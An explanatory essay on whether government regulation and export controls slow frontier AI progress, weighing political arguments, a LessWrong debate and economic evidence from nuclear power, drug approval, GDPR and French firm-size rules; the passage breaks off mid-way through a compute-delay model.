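# Does government intervention slow AI progress by harming the industry?

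## What does the argument claim, and who makes it?

Government intervention in artificial intelligence (AI) means any government act that changes what AI companies may do or what it costs them. Examples include export controls on AI chips, safety rules for developers, bans on particular uses, subsidies, and decisions on permits for data centres. Politicians, investors, forecasters and people who fear the technology disagree about whether intervention slows AI progress, meaning it delays when the most capable systems reach a given level of ability.

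Many people think government intervention slows AI progress. They argue that governments harm the industries they intervene in and that a harmed industry advances more slowly, so intervention in AI will delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Opponents of regulation warn against it on these grounds, while some people who want AI slowed welcome even bad policy for the same reason. Some forecasters predict later dates for AGI because they expect intervention to slow progress.

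### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Intervention harms AI companies. They lose profit, sales, investment, inputs or freedom to operate.
2. The harm cuts the money, compute, people or time available for research at the frontier, meaning work on the most capable systems of the day by the few developers who build them.
3. With less of these inputs, the best available capability improves more slowly.
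4. Slower improvement makes AGI arrive later, or makes it less likely to arrive at all.

Harming the industry delays AI progress only if every step of the argument holds, and a large loss to the industry can have very little effect on research.

Step 4 also combines two claims: that AGI will arrive later, and that it is less likely to arrive at all. Let P(t) be the probability that AGI has arrived by year t. A pure delay of d years shifts the curve to the right, giving P(t − d). If a forecaster gave 50% by 2035 and 60% by 2038, a three-year delay would lower the 2038 figure to 50% without changing the probability that AGI ever arrives. That probability would fall only if something else happened, such as a lasting ban or a war during the extra years.

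Money buys the other inputs in step 2. Developers get it from customers and investors, and a government can deter either. For example, if liability law let injured people sue developers over what their models do, companies would pay damages and investors would grow warier. The industry evidently cares about liability. When the White House proposed in March 2026 to shield developers from lawsuits and override state laws on their liability, technology companies praised the plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

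Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. Export controls reduce it for developers in the target country. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American AI chips for Chinese buyers, and none had shipped. A bill in Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

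"People" here means the researchers and engineers who can do frontier work. A government that refuses them visas or frightens them away reduces its own country's supply, though not necessarily the world's.

Time is the least obvious input to AI progress. A developer with money, chips and staff still progresses more slowly if it must wait for a permit before training a model, or if its researchers spend weeks on paperwork. Lau and colleagues noted that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, proposes giving the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A developer would lose sales as soon as a halt began, but it would lose research time only if it couldn't work on its next model during the halt.

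### Four outcomes that people run together

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating four different quantities as one:

- **Industry profit** is what AI companies and their suppliers earn.
- **Spread of use** is how many people and firms use AI, and for how much of their work.
- **Pace of the frontier** is how fast the best available capability improves.
- **Probability of AGI** is the chance that AGI arrives by a given date, or ever.

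A developer's profit can fall without any change in its research. For example, a hypothetical developer has yearly sales of $10 billion. It spends $6 billion on research and $3 billion on serving customers and everything else, leaving $1 billion in profit. The government then forbids its chatbot to give medical advice. Sales drop to $9 billion, and non-research costs drop to $2.6 billion because there are fewer users to serve. If managers leave the research budget alone, profit falls by 60%, to $0.4 billion, and the same researchers run the same experiments as before.

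Government can also slow AI progress without harming the industry. Suppose it instead caps the size of training runs for this developer and all its rivals. Research spending falls to $4 billion, no competitor pulls ahead, sales hold at $10 billion and profit triples, while progress at the frontier slows. Harm to the industry is therefore neither enough to slow research nor necessary for it, and anyone who argues from harm has to show the connection case by case.

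Real disputes often mix these quantities. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants Congress to override state AI laws, and its chief economist estimated that doing so would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that about $561 billion of that, over 90%, is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show when a more capable model will appear.

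Officials also have separate policies for spreading the use of AI. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress for grants, tax incentives and technical help so that small businesses would deploy more AI tools. Such a programme could succeed completely, or a state law could discourage the same businesses from using AI and do real economic damage, with little effect on frontier development either way.

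### Opponents of regulation

The investor Elad Gil stated the general premise plainly in his 2023 essay *AI Regulation*. He wrote that in most cases regulation "can be very negative for an industry and its evolution" because it locks in established companies, pushes work overseas and raises costs. His evidence came from other industries, chiefly nuclear power and medicine. He made a few exceptions, starting with export controls on advanced chip technology. Anyone who supports chip controls in order to hold a rival back already accepts steps 2 and 3 as they apply to compute.

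Vice President J. D. Vance made the same argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He did connect the harm to inputs. On money, he attributed American research investment to the country's open regulatory environment, and said that the United States would probably receive over half of an estimated $700 billion of AI spending in 2028. On compute, he complained that friendly countries were driving reliable power off their grids while the industry needed it. He also said that overregulation would deter innovators from taking risks, and that smaller firms faced endless compliance costs under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. The free-market R Street Institute, in *Vice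 President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, welcomed the speech as a rejection of European-style precautionary regulation.

Ten months later President Donald Trump used the argument against state laws. "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", he wrote in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He complained that fifty different state regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate beyond their own borders. The order set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

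In March 2026 the White House followed with its legislative framework, telling Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (quoted in Law360, *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026). Officials said they worried that a fragmented set of state laws would undermine innovation and competitiveness (summarised by the law firm Morgan Lewis in *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026).

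These statements rely almost entirely on step 1. Their weak point is that they emphasize harm to small firms, while the frontier developers are mostly incumbents. Trump singled out start-ups, and Vance spoke of smaller firms. In December 2026, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said at a panel that Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most and that some services might withdraw from difficult states. Vance and Gil both added that regulation protects incumbents. If rules burden small firms that build products on other companies' models, and shelter the few companies that train the largest ones, step 2 may fail for the developers who matter. Opponents of regulation could reasonably answer that today's start-ups will become frontier developers, but that is a claim about the long run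 and needs its own evidence.

Trump's order also has an odd scope if the concern is frontier AI. He told his advisers to draft a law that would override state AI rules but leave alone lawful state rules on AI compute and data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. A state that keeps data centres out affects frontier AI development much more directly than one that regulates hiring software.

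Most of this group do not need step 4, because they speak of winning a race, and their concern is who gets there first. If American developers slowed down and Chinese ones did not, Vance's and Trump's fear would come true, but AGI might arrive on nearly the same date. Gil went further and predicted that regulation would send the work abroad. To the extent that he is right, this counts against the idea that regulation by one country delays AGI.

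The warning has had mixed political success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Governors have been more receptive. They vetoed or derailed several broad state bills they considered too onerous for the industry's development, according to Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026). State legislators responded with narrower bills on chatbots and children, on employers' use of AI, and on what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Only the last group mainly concerns developers' own conduct with powerful models. By late November 2026 the federal government had produced an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, but no statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

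### People who want AI slowed

If AGI could kill or disempower humanity, as some people think, a government that damages its own AI industry might benefit everyone. A May 2025 exchange on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk, shows this reasoning and its weaknesses.

The argument began with Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), an attack on the Trump administration's AI policy. The administration had just scrapped the "diffusion rule", a Biden-era regulation that sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips each could buy. Mowshowitz accused officials of undermining their own goal of winning the AI race by steering chips to Gulf states, from which he thought some would leak to China, cutting support for nuclear power, putting up barriers to foreign researchers and antagonising allies. He suspected that they had mistaken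 chip makers' revenue for national advantage, which he thought depends on who ends up holding the chips, and so were maximising industry profit at the expense of America's position at the frontier. He also thought that more safety and security work would help the United States win, so he did not accept that every burden on the industry slows it.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, found it strange that Mowshowitz wanted this. He asked why anyone would persuade one side in a dangerous race to stop hindering itself. He compared Mowshowitz to the engineer in an old joke about the French Revolution. The guillotine jams for a priest and then for a drunkard, and the crowd releases both, but the engineer, who is next, explains what is wrong with it. Ngo argued that urging America to "actually win" works against the international cooperation that safety may require.

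Another commenter, orthonormal, defended Mowshowitz, arguing that he thinks nobody should build superintelligence soon and was writing to show people who disagree that chip controls make sense even on their own premises. That seems right about Mowshowitz's logic, but it doesn't fully answer Ngo. An official who took all of Mowshowitz's advice would also build nuclear plants and recruit researchers, and according to steps 2 and 3, both would speed up AI progress.

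Thane Ruthenis stated the pro-harm view outright: self-inflicted American damage is good and nobody should interrupt it. He did not mean all of it, though. In his comment on Mowshowitz's post he sorted the damage by whom it slows:

| Effect on US developers | Effect on others | His examples | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Speeds them up | OpenAI releasing a model openly | Bad |
| Slows them | Speeds them up | Selling chips abroad, discouraging immigration, badly placed data centres, warning buyers off Huawei's AI chips | Possibly good |
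| Slows them | None | Botching the expansion of nuclear power | Great |
| Slows them | Slows them | None given | Great |

Ruthenis thought a case where America slows and other countries gain was possibly good, because he expected those countries to waste what they gained. He argued that Chinese companies are fast followers with little interest in risky innovation, so a chip in China adds less to progress towards AGI than the same chip in California. He thought Chinese companies would race only if American companies persuaded them to, and that American companies would stop promoting a race if they expected to lose.

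Another commenter, sanxiyn, disputed this description of China, arguing that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had built an innovative model and that its founder had said in interviews that he wanted to overcome his country's reluctance to innovate. Ruthenis answered that DeepSeek had optimised existing ideas but had not produced a new one on the scale of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. They did not settle the question. If sanxiyn is closer to the truth, policies in that row move progress from one country to another without slowing it much.

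Ruthenis also considered two objections to his own view. The first was that American companies might be more careful than others, so keeping them ahead could be safer. He found this weak. The second, which he took more seriously, was that keeping chips in Western hands might make a future ban on AGI research easier to enforce. He said he would still trade that advantage for a few more years.

Unlike Vance or Trump, Ruthenis needs all four steps, and he needs the last one to hold for the whole world. He argued about step 4 at some length but mostly took step 2 for granted, which is risky, as one of his own examples, nuclear power, shows. Replying to Mowshowitz's complaint about nuclear policy, ErickBall noted that if superintelligence is about eight years away or less, practically none of the data centres that matter will run on new American nuclear plants. If so, botching the nuclear programme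 does harm without delaying AI. Ruthenis conceded in a footnote that some of these policies could be terrible for the world overall, so it matters whether they cause any delay.

### Forecasters who expect delay

The third group expects intervention, without fearing it or hoping for it, and adjusts its forecasts to match. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes forecasts of AI progress, estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that dramatically speeds up economic growth (a lower bar than automating all work). He thought it would probably arrive within about 15 years if there were no substantial delays or disasters such as a war. After he allowed for delays, notably from regulation, and for the chance that his model was wrong, his median estimate rose to between 20 and 30 years.

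There is a plausible case for expecting such delay. Most people are not keen to have AI upend their lives, and they will ask for rules once they see it coming, which they will because capabilities grow over years in products that the public uses. The rules would be easy to enforce, since progress depends on large stocks of chips that very few factories make. But AI could benefit nearly everyone, the largest technology companies have political influence, and American officials fear falling behind China, all of which make such rules less likely. Events in 2026 fit both accounts. The federal government spent the year trying to remove state rules. In November, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, and Democrats, many of whom had promised oversight of AI companies, won both houses of Congress, as Lau and colleagues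 reported.

A critic accepted that regulation might cause delay but thought Barnett gave it too much weight. Barnett had put only a 2% chance on transformative AI before 2030, while a well-known model of AI progress, run with aggressive assumptions, gave about 28%. He said the gap arose mainly because the model leaves out regulation, coordinated slowdowns and war. The critic replied that even if AI advanced extremely fast in the next few years, there should be at least a 20% chance that nothing significant held it up. Since 20% of 28% is 5.6%, that would nearly triple Barnett's figure, even without counting cases where a delay is brief. Barnett agreed that he should probably have said 3 to 6%. His published figure later rose to 5% and then to 18%, though he attributed much of the later revision to the tool he used to draw the curve.

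Because regulation is uncertain, anyone who forecasts this way should widen the range of dates more than they push it back. Moving every date back by the average expected delay in effect rules out the possibility that governments do little.

The critic's second point, which concerned step 2, was that rules tend to slow the broad public deployment of AI, but a developer could still use its own systems internally to speed up its research. That would involve no product launch for a regulator to block, and he found it quite unclear whether governments would restrict it. Barnett's longer dates depend on governments restricting this internal use. A forecast of "more regulation" does not establish that they will, and most of the state laws that Trump and Vance's allies spent 2026 fighting do not impose such restrictions.

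## Has regulation slowed technical progress in other industries?

Elad Gil's evidence against regulating AI came mainly from nuclear power and medicine. Pethokoukis, in *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI*, adds more examples, including environmental reviews that held up power lines, and European privacy rules that discouraged venture investment. He contrasts these with the internet of the 1990s, which the US government mostly left alone.

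Such examples don't establish much on their own. An industry can stagnate for many reasons while a government is regulating it. Governments also don't choose industries to regulate at random, a problem that IZA World of Labor's *Impacts of regulation on eco-innovation and job creation* raises for research on environmental rules. They often step in after an accident, which can drive away customers and investors by itself. To show that regulation slowed innovation, a researcher has to measure innovation and compare it with innovation in the same industry abroad, innovation at similar firms the rule didn't cover, or a forecast based on earlier years. Economists have done this for medicines, phone apps and French firms. For nuclear power, the most popular example, they have mostly measured the cost of building reactors.

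### Nuclear power

American reactors became far more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, about a third of the country's nuclear fleet was still under construction. Delays and costs at those plants then rose sharply, according to *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power. Nobody began building another American reactor until 2009.

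*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost of a new plant more than doubled, whereas planning guidelines assume that it falls by a few per cent. An average over many designs could hide some that became cheaper, so the researchers also checked the four standard designs with the most capacity separately. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

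It is harder to say how much of this increase safety rules caused. In itemised costs for one standard Westinghouse design, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72% of the increase from 1976 to 1987. The government database that supplied the figures listed many reasons for the rise, including a growing number of safety rules and codes, design changes during construction, engineering work done too little ahead of building, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. Regulation and bad management both contributed to most of these problems, and the accounts don't separate their effects.

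To get a percentage, Eash-Gates and colleagues took a single component, the containment building, which is an airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. They modelled its direct cost per watt of the plant's capacity like this:

C = Σ (V/Q) × (f·p + w/v)

The sum is over the building's materials. V is the volume of the structure, Q the plant's electrical output, f the material's share of the volume, p its price, w the hourly wage, and v the volume that a worker installs in an hour. If work slows down, v falls and the cost rises, even if the design and prices stay the same. That is mostly what happened between 1976 and 1987, when the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by 40% and the amount of concrete fell by 50%.

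From 1976 to 2017, the building's cost more than doubled. The researchers attributed about 30% of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on site, and about another 30% to redesign. That leaves roughly 40% for work that slowed for reasons no regulation directly required. Interviews with workers suggest why it slowed. Skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, work areas were overcrowded, or the schedules of different trades clashed.

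The 30% is probably too low an estimate of what safety cost, because Westinghouse's redesign was partly meant to make the reactor safer, along with simpler and easier to build. It separated the steel shell from the concrete so that air could cool the reactor without an operator's help, which required much thicker steel. The researchers also had to use their own judgement about what caused each change, and the containment building's direct costs were only 3 to 4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987. Quoting the figure as the share of nuclear power's troubles that regulation caused would be a mistake.

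*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and finds that the American cost increase was unusual. Costs rose much more slowly in many other countries, and in South Korea they fell continuously. South Korea has a nuclear safety regulator too, so regulation alone doesn't make reactors ever more expensive. It also has a single utility that designs, builds, owns and runs all its plants, and it began by importing large foreign reactors instead of developing its own.

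American plants also differed a lot from each other. St. Lucie-2 in Florida, one of the last to be finished, took six years and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt, which the Breakthrough Institute considers fairly competitive for a large power plant. The institute thinks stable regulation helps keep costs down, but demand for electricity, economic growth and manufacturing skill may matter just as much. Weak demand could produce the American pattern by itself, since a utility has less reason to hurry when it no longer needs the power soon.

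Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accused Lovering and colleagues of cherry-picking data and ignoring problems with the French figures. They also objected to the use of "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built in one night, and so leaves out interest. This omission matters because delay is one of the main effects of regulation. If a utility has already spent $5 billion and a rule delays the plant by three years, interest at 8% adds about $1.3 billion, which the overnight cost excludes. The historical costs that Eash-Gates and colleagues used also leave out interest.

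Safety regulation very likely made American reactors more expensive, though nobody has established by how much. It is less clear whether regulation slowed nuclear technology. Westinghouse kept developing its passively cooled design during decades when the United States started building almost no plants. Fewer orders presumably meant less money for new designs, but these studies don't estimate how much less.

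### Medicines

In 1962 Congress tightened the law on new drugs after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. American manufacturers already had to show that a new drug was safe, and the new law also required them to prove that it worked. It also gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more control over human trials.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared if the law had not changed in 1962. Using data from before the change, he built a model that predicted the number of new drugs mainly from the past size of the market. It predicted that companies would continue to introduce roughly 40 drugs with new active ingredients a year, but they introduced about 16. Peltzman attributed nearly all of the gap to the new law. He also found little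 sign that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen, although the law was meant to keep them off the market.

The main objection to Peltzman's study is that it compared the actual number of new drugs with a forecast that may have been too high. The number had begun to fall before 1962. Chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide would have made drug companies more cautious whatever Congress did.

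Britain is a better comparison, because it had similar science and many of the same companies but didn't require proof of effectiveness until the 1970s. The pharmacologist William Wardell (1973) compared the two countries over the decade after the American law changed and found that nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States.

Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), compared how many new drugs the United States and Britain produced per dollar of research. During the 1960s that number fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline reflects every cause of the American decline except the American law, the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. That is a large increase, though the cost also rose about threefold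 in Britain without such a law. Regulation may also explain some of the British decline, because Britain had started to review drugs for safety and British companies wanted to sell in America.

Of the cases here, medicine best supports the premise. The rule applied to research itself, because a company can't learn whether a drug works without testing it on people, and the FDA controlled those tests.

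Abiri (2025), a law professor who rejects the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race, draws a more optimistic lesson from drug regulation in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The FDA's median review time fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years. The reform let the agency charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. Some of the delay had therefore come from a shortage of staff, and the agency could reduce it without abolishing the requirement for proof. But more than half of new drugs now go through faster programmes or get special treatment, so part of the improvement may come from lighter regulation. These figures also cover only the final review, which follows years of trials.

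### Data protection

The GDPR, the European data-protection law that J. D. Vance complained about in Paris, took effect in May 2018. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of existing apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of how users choose apps and developers decide to launch them, the researchers estimated that app use would fall by about a third in the long run.

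The economists argue that losing so many apps matters, even though most apps have few users, because nobody knows beforehand which ones will succeed. If developers make half as many apps, some of the apps they never make would have been hits.

The comparison is weak, though, because developers sell apps worldwide, which leaves no obvious group unaffected by the law. The estimate therefore relies heavily on comparing the years before and after May 2018, and anything else that changed in Google's store at the time could distort it.

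Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European technology companies before and after the GDPR took effect, using American companies as a comparison group. In a 2018 working paper, they estimated that the GDPR cut the number of weekly deals in Europe by 17.6% and the money raised in an average deal by 39.6%. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), also reported fewer deals and less money.

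These are short-run effects, and investors may have only been waiting to see how strictly governments would enforce the law. The comparison can also exaggerate the worldwide loss. If an investor moves $1 million from a Berlin company to a Boston company, Europe loses $1 million and the gap between the two groups widens by $2 million, but the world total stays the same.

Abiri relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argues that Europe trails America in technology mainly because of fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. She may well be right, but her explanation doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, because Europe was already behind before 2018 and they estimated only what changed afterwards.

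### French firms with 49 employees

Drug companies and app developers all faced the new rules at about the same time. French labour law makes it easier to compare firms that faced the rules with firms that didn't, because many duties applied only once a firm had 50 employees. A firm with 49 could avoid them by not growing. These duties included setting up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, creating a health and safety committee and appointing a union representative.

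Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023) to study 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. In their model, a firm has n product lines and grows by innovating. Each successful innovation adds one line, and the number of employees rises in proportion. The regulation works like a tax at rate τ on the whole profit of any firm at or above the threshold of N lines. Research has diminishing returns, and the parameter η, which they set at 1.5, expresses how quickly its cost rises.

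A firm just below the threshold has the worst incentives. If it wins one more line, it must pay the tax on the profit from all its lines, old and new. A firm already above the threshold loses only the tax on the extra line. Choosing the most profitable amount of research gives these results, where z is the innovation per line of a small firm far from the threshold:

| Size of firm | Innovation per line | As a share of z |
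|---|---|---|
| Well below 50 employees | z | 100% |
| Just below 50 | z(1 − τN)^(1/(η−1)) | about 40% |
| 50 or more | z(1 − τ)^(1/(η−1)) | about 95% |

The last column uses their estimate of 2.6% for τ and sets 50 employees equal to roughly 14 lines in the model. In the data, the share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size, drops suddenly just below 50 employees, and then rises again more slowly.

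Firms near the threshold might differ from others in some unrelated way, so Aghion and colleagues ran a second test on 20,640 exporting manufacturers. They studied how firms responded when foreign demand for their products rose for reasons outside their control. A 10% larger market normally led to about 1.1% more patents two years later. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less, as one would expect if they were reluctant to grow.

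They estimated that the regulation reduced innovation across the French economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. This estimate is much less certain than the drop at the threshold, because it applies the model to firms far from the threshold. Half of their simulated estimates lay between about 1% and 10.5%. Varying η alone produced losses from 2.9% to 9.2%. Among exporting manufacturers, the estimated loss was around 15%.

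For frontier AI, the more important finding is that there was no significant loss of radical patents, which Aghion and colleagues defined as the 10% most cited in their field and year. There was a clear loss among the other 90%. A second measure of novelty, based on the text of the patents, gave the same result.

The reason, in the model, is that a firm that crosses the threshold pays the tax on its existing business whether it grows a little or a lot, so it may as well grow a lot. With the same numbers as before, an innovation that adds one line loses about 37% of its payoff to the tax. A radical innovation, assumed to add about four lines, loses only about 11%, so a firm that does innovate will aim for a radical one.

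This supports the view that burdensome regulation would leave major advances alone, but Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that Griffith and Macartney (2014) found the reverse. That study compared the patents of multinational companies' subsidiaries across countries, and found that radical innovation suffered under stronger job protection while incremental innovation did not. Comparing countries is riskier than comparing firms within one country, because countries differ in so many other ways. On the other hand, Griffith and Macartney studied multinationals, while the French study started with firms of 10 to 100 employees and left out the largest ones. Its main results held when the sample included firms with up to 1,000 employees, but firms of that size are still far from being able to finance frontier AI.

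### Can rules make companies more inventive?

Some economists think regulation can speed up technical progress. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find better methods, and that the gains can partly or even fully cover the cost of complying. The weak version of this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, is that rules lead to more innovation, and the strong version is that they also make the regulated companies more productive.

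Abiri regards environmental regulation as perhaps the strongest evidence against the idea that safety slows progress. He writes that a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 58 international studies, confirms that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation rather than suppress it". But his footnote cites Cohen and Tubb's *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (2018), which pooled 103 publications and covered productivity and competitiveness, not innovation.

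Their results are also much less favourable than his sentence suggests. Among more than 2,000 estimates, some were positive and some negative, and the most likely result was no statistically significant effect, which is far from consistent proof that rules drive innovation. Positive effects were more common in studies of whole countries or regions than in studies of firms and industries. Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong version of the hypothesis, since rules might harm some companies while helping the country.

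A different meta-analysis does match Abiri's number. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* pools 58 papers and reports that environmental regulation generally had a positive effect on green innovation, and that flexible rules could foster it. But this result covers only green innovation, which companies have an obvious reason to pursue when a government makes pollution expensive. They may have taken the engineers from other projects, and a count of green patents wouldn't show what those engineers would otherwise have invented. Some measures of how strict a country's environmental policy is also include public money for clean-energy research, in which case the funding may have caused the innovation rather than the regulation.

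The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls the overall evidence on the hypothesis inconclusive. That seems fair for the strong version, but the weak version has decent support, as long as "innovation" means the kind the rule requires.

Abiri's example of Tesla fits this reading. California required carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, and those that fell short could buy credits from companies, such as Tesla, that sold more than required. The rule created demand for one technology at the expense of another. A rule requiring AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities might likewise produce better tests, but we still wouldn't know whether the models themselves would improve faster or slower.

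He also points to Britain's "regulatory sandbox", in which financial start-ups can try out products under the regulator's supervision. Participants raised 15% more funding and were 50% more likely to raise capital than companies that faced the ordinary rules without such help. But if anything, this suggests that dealing with the ordinary rules was a burden.

### What carries over to AI

The studies support a modest version of the premise. Rules often reduce the number of new products and start-ups, or the flow of minor improvements, and occasionally the reduction is large. But most of these researchers weren't measuring anything like the pace of progress at the frontier:

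| Study | What it measured | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eash-Gates and colleagues | Cost of building reactors | Cost of building data centres |
| Peltzman | New drugs on sale each year | New models released each year |
| Janssen and colleagues | Apps entering and leaving a store | Products built on AI models |
| Jia and colleagues | Venture deals | Funding for AI start-ups |
| Aghion and colleagues | Patents from small and medium firms | Improvements by many smaller developers |
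| Cohen and Tubb | Productivity and competitiveness | Productivity of AI companies |

Progress at the frontier depends on the best system anyone has built. Suppose 100 companies develop AI and three of them are far ahead. If a rule drives 50 of the others out of business, the number of developers halves, and a study like that of Janssen and colleagues would show severe harm. But the best available model might be just as good as before. It would be worse only if one of the 50 would have overtaken the leaders, or if the leaders had been learning from them. A more relevant study would track something like the best battery, or the most effective treatment for a particular disease, before and after a rule took effect.

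Compliance costs could even help the leading AI companies if Gil and Vance are right that regulation protects incumbents. Pethokoukis quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who expects the power of a few large AI companies to lead to still more regulation. Pethokoukis thinks this would reduce innovation and raise prices, which is plausible for most products. But in frontier AI, losing small competitors might leave the leaders with more money and staff.

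The French estimate gives a rough sense of how long a delay might be. Suppose a certain AI capability is five years away, and regulation slows progress by the French average of 5.7%. The capability would then take 5/0.943, or about 5.3 years, a delay of less than four months. If progress slowed by 15%, the loss among exporting manufacturers, the delay would be between 10 and 11 months. We have no good reason to expect either number to hold for AI, but the calculation shows that a real loss of innovation can mean a fairly short delay.

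Regulation could also slow major advances in AI, even though radical patents escaped its effects in France. The French rule depended on the number of employees, so the extra burden didn't grow with the importance of an invention. A licence requirement for the largest training runs would place the burden on the most ambitious projects, removing the incentive to attempt a major advance rather than a small one. Frontier progress also isn't always radical in the French sense. If it comes mostly from many small gains in efficiency, it depends on the kind of innovation that suffered in France.

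Drug regulation is the closest precedent for requiring a licence to train an AI model, because a drug company needs permission before it can run its most important experiments. The GDPR is a better precedent for rules on how chatbots may use their users' data, which don't require a developer to get permission before training its next model.

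## How much delay does a given loss of compute cause?

Taxes, chip bans, limits on data centres and caps on training runs can all reduce the compute that developers have for research. The resulting delay in reaching a given capability depends partly on the size of the loss, but often more on whether compute keeps growing afterwards. In forecasters' models, a developer that permanently loses half its research compute falls only a few months behind, while one whose compute stops growing can fall years behind even if it keeps all its chips.

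### Why progress slows less than compute shrinks

A developer that has to cut a tenth of its experiments will cut the ones it expects to learn least from, so it loses less than a tenth of what it would have learned. Some research also depends more on people's time than on chips. Economists use an elasticity, written ε, to measure how strongly the pace of research responds to compute. If ε is 1, halving compute halves the pace. If ε is 1/2, it cuts the pace to 1/√2, or about 71%, of what it was.

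The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applied this to what he calls the takeoff period. It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, capability improves at the pace

pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is the capability of the developer's best model, on a scale from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. K is the developer's total compute, and x is the research share, the fraction of K that goes into making models more capable. φ(F) is how productive research is when the best model has capability F. It rises with F because better models help with the research.

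K grows over time, which is the other reason a loss of compute causes a less than proportional delay. A slowed developer reaches the later stages at a later date, when it has more chips than it would have had on the original date.

To get from the pace to an arrival date, Gan divides both sides of the equation by φ(F) and adds up the result from F = 0 to F = 1. This gives the total amount of research needed to get through the period, which is the same for a fast developer and a slow one. Setting the two totals equal gives

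e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

T₀ is the number of months the period takes at full speed, with research share x₀, and T is the number it takes with research share x. e is the base of natural logarithms. γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, (xK)^ε, and equals ε times the monthly growth rate of compute. φ no longer appears, so anyone who knows T₀ doesn't also need to know how much AI helps with the research.

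In Gan's example, the period takes 18 months at full speed, half of all compute goes to research, ε is 1/2, and compute doubles every six months. Research capacity then doubles every 12 months, so γ is ln 2/12 and e^(γT₀) is 2^1.5, or about 2.83. If the developer halves its research share to 25%, the last bracket, 1.83, is multiplied by √2 to give 2.59. Adding 1 gives 3.59, and research capacity that starts at 1 takes 22.1 months to reach that level. Losing half its research compute therefore delays the developer by 4.1 months.

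Gan reports the result for halving. The other rows in this table are arithmetic with the same formula:

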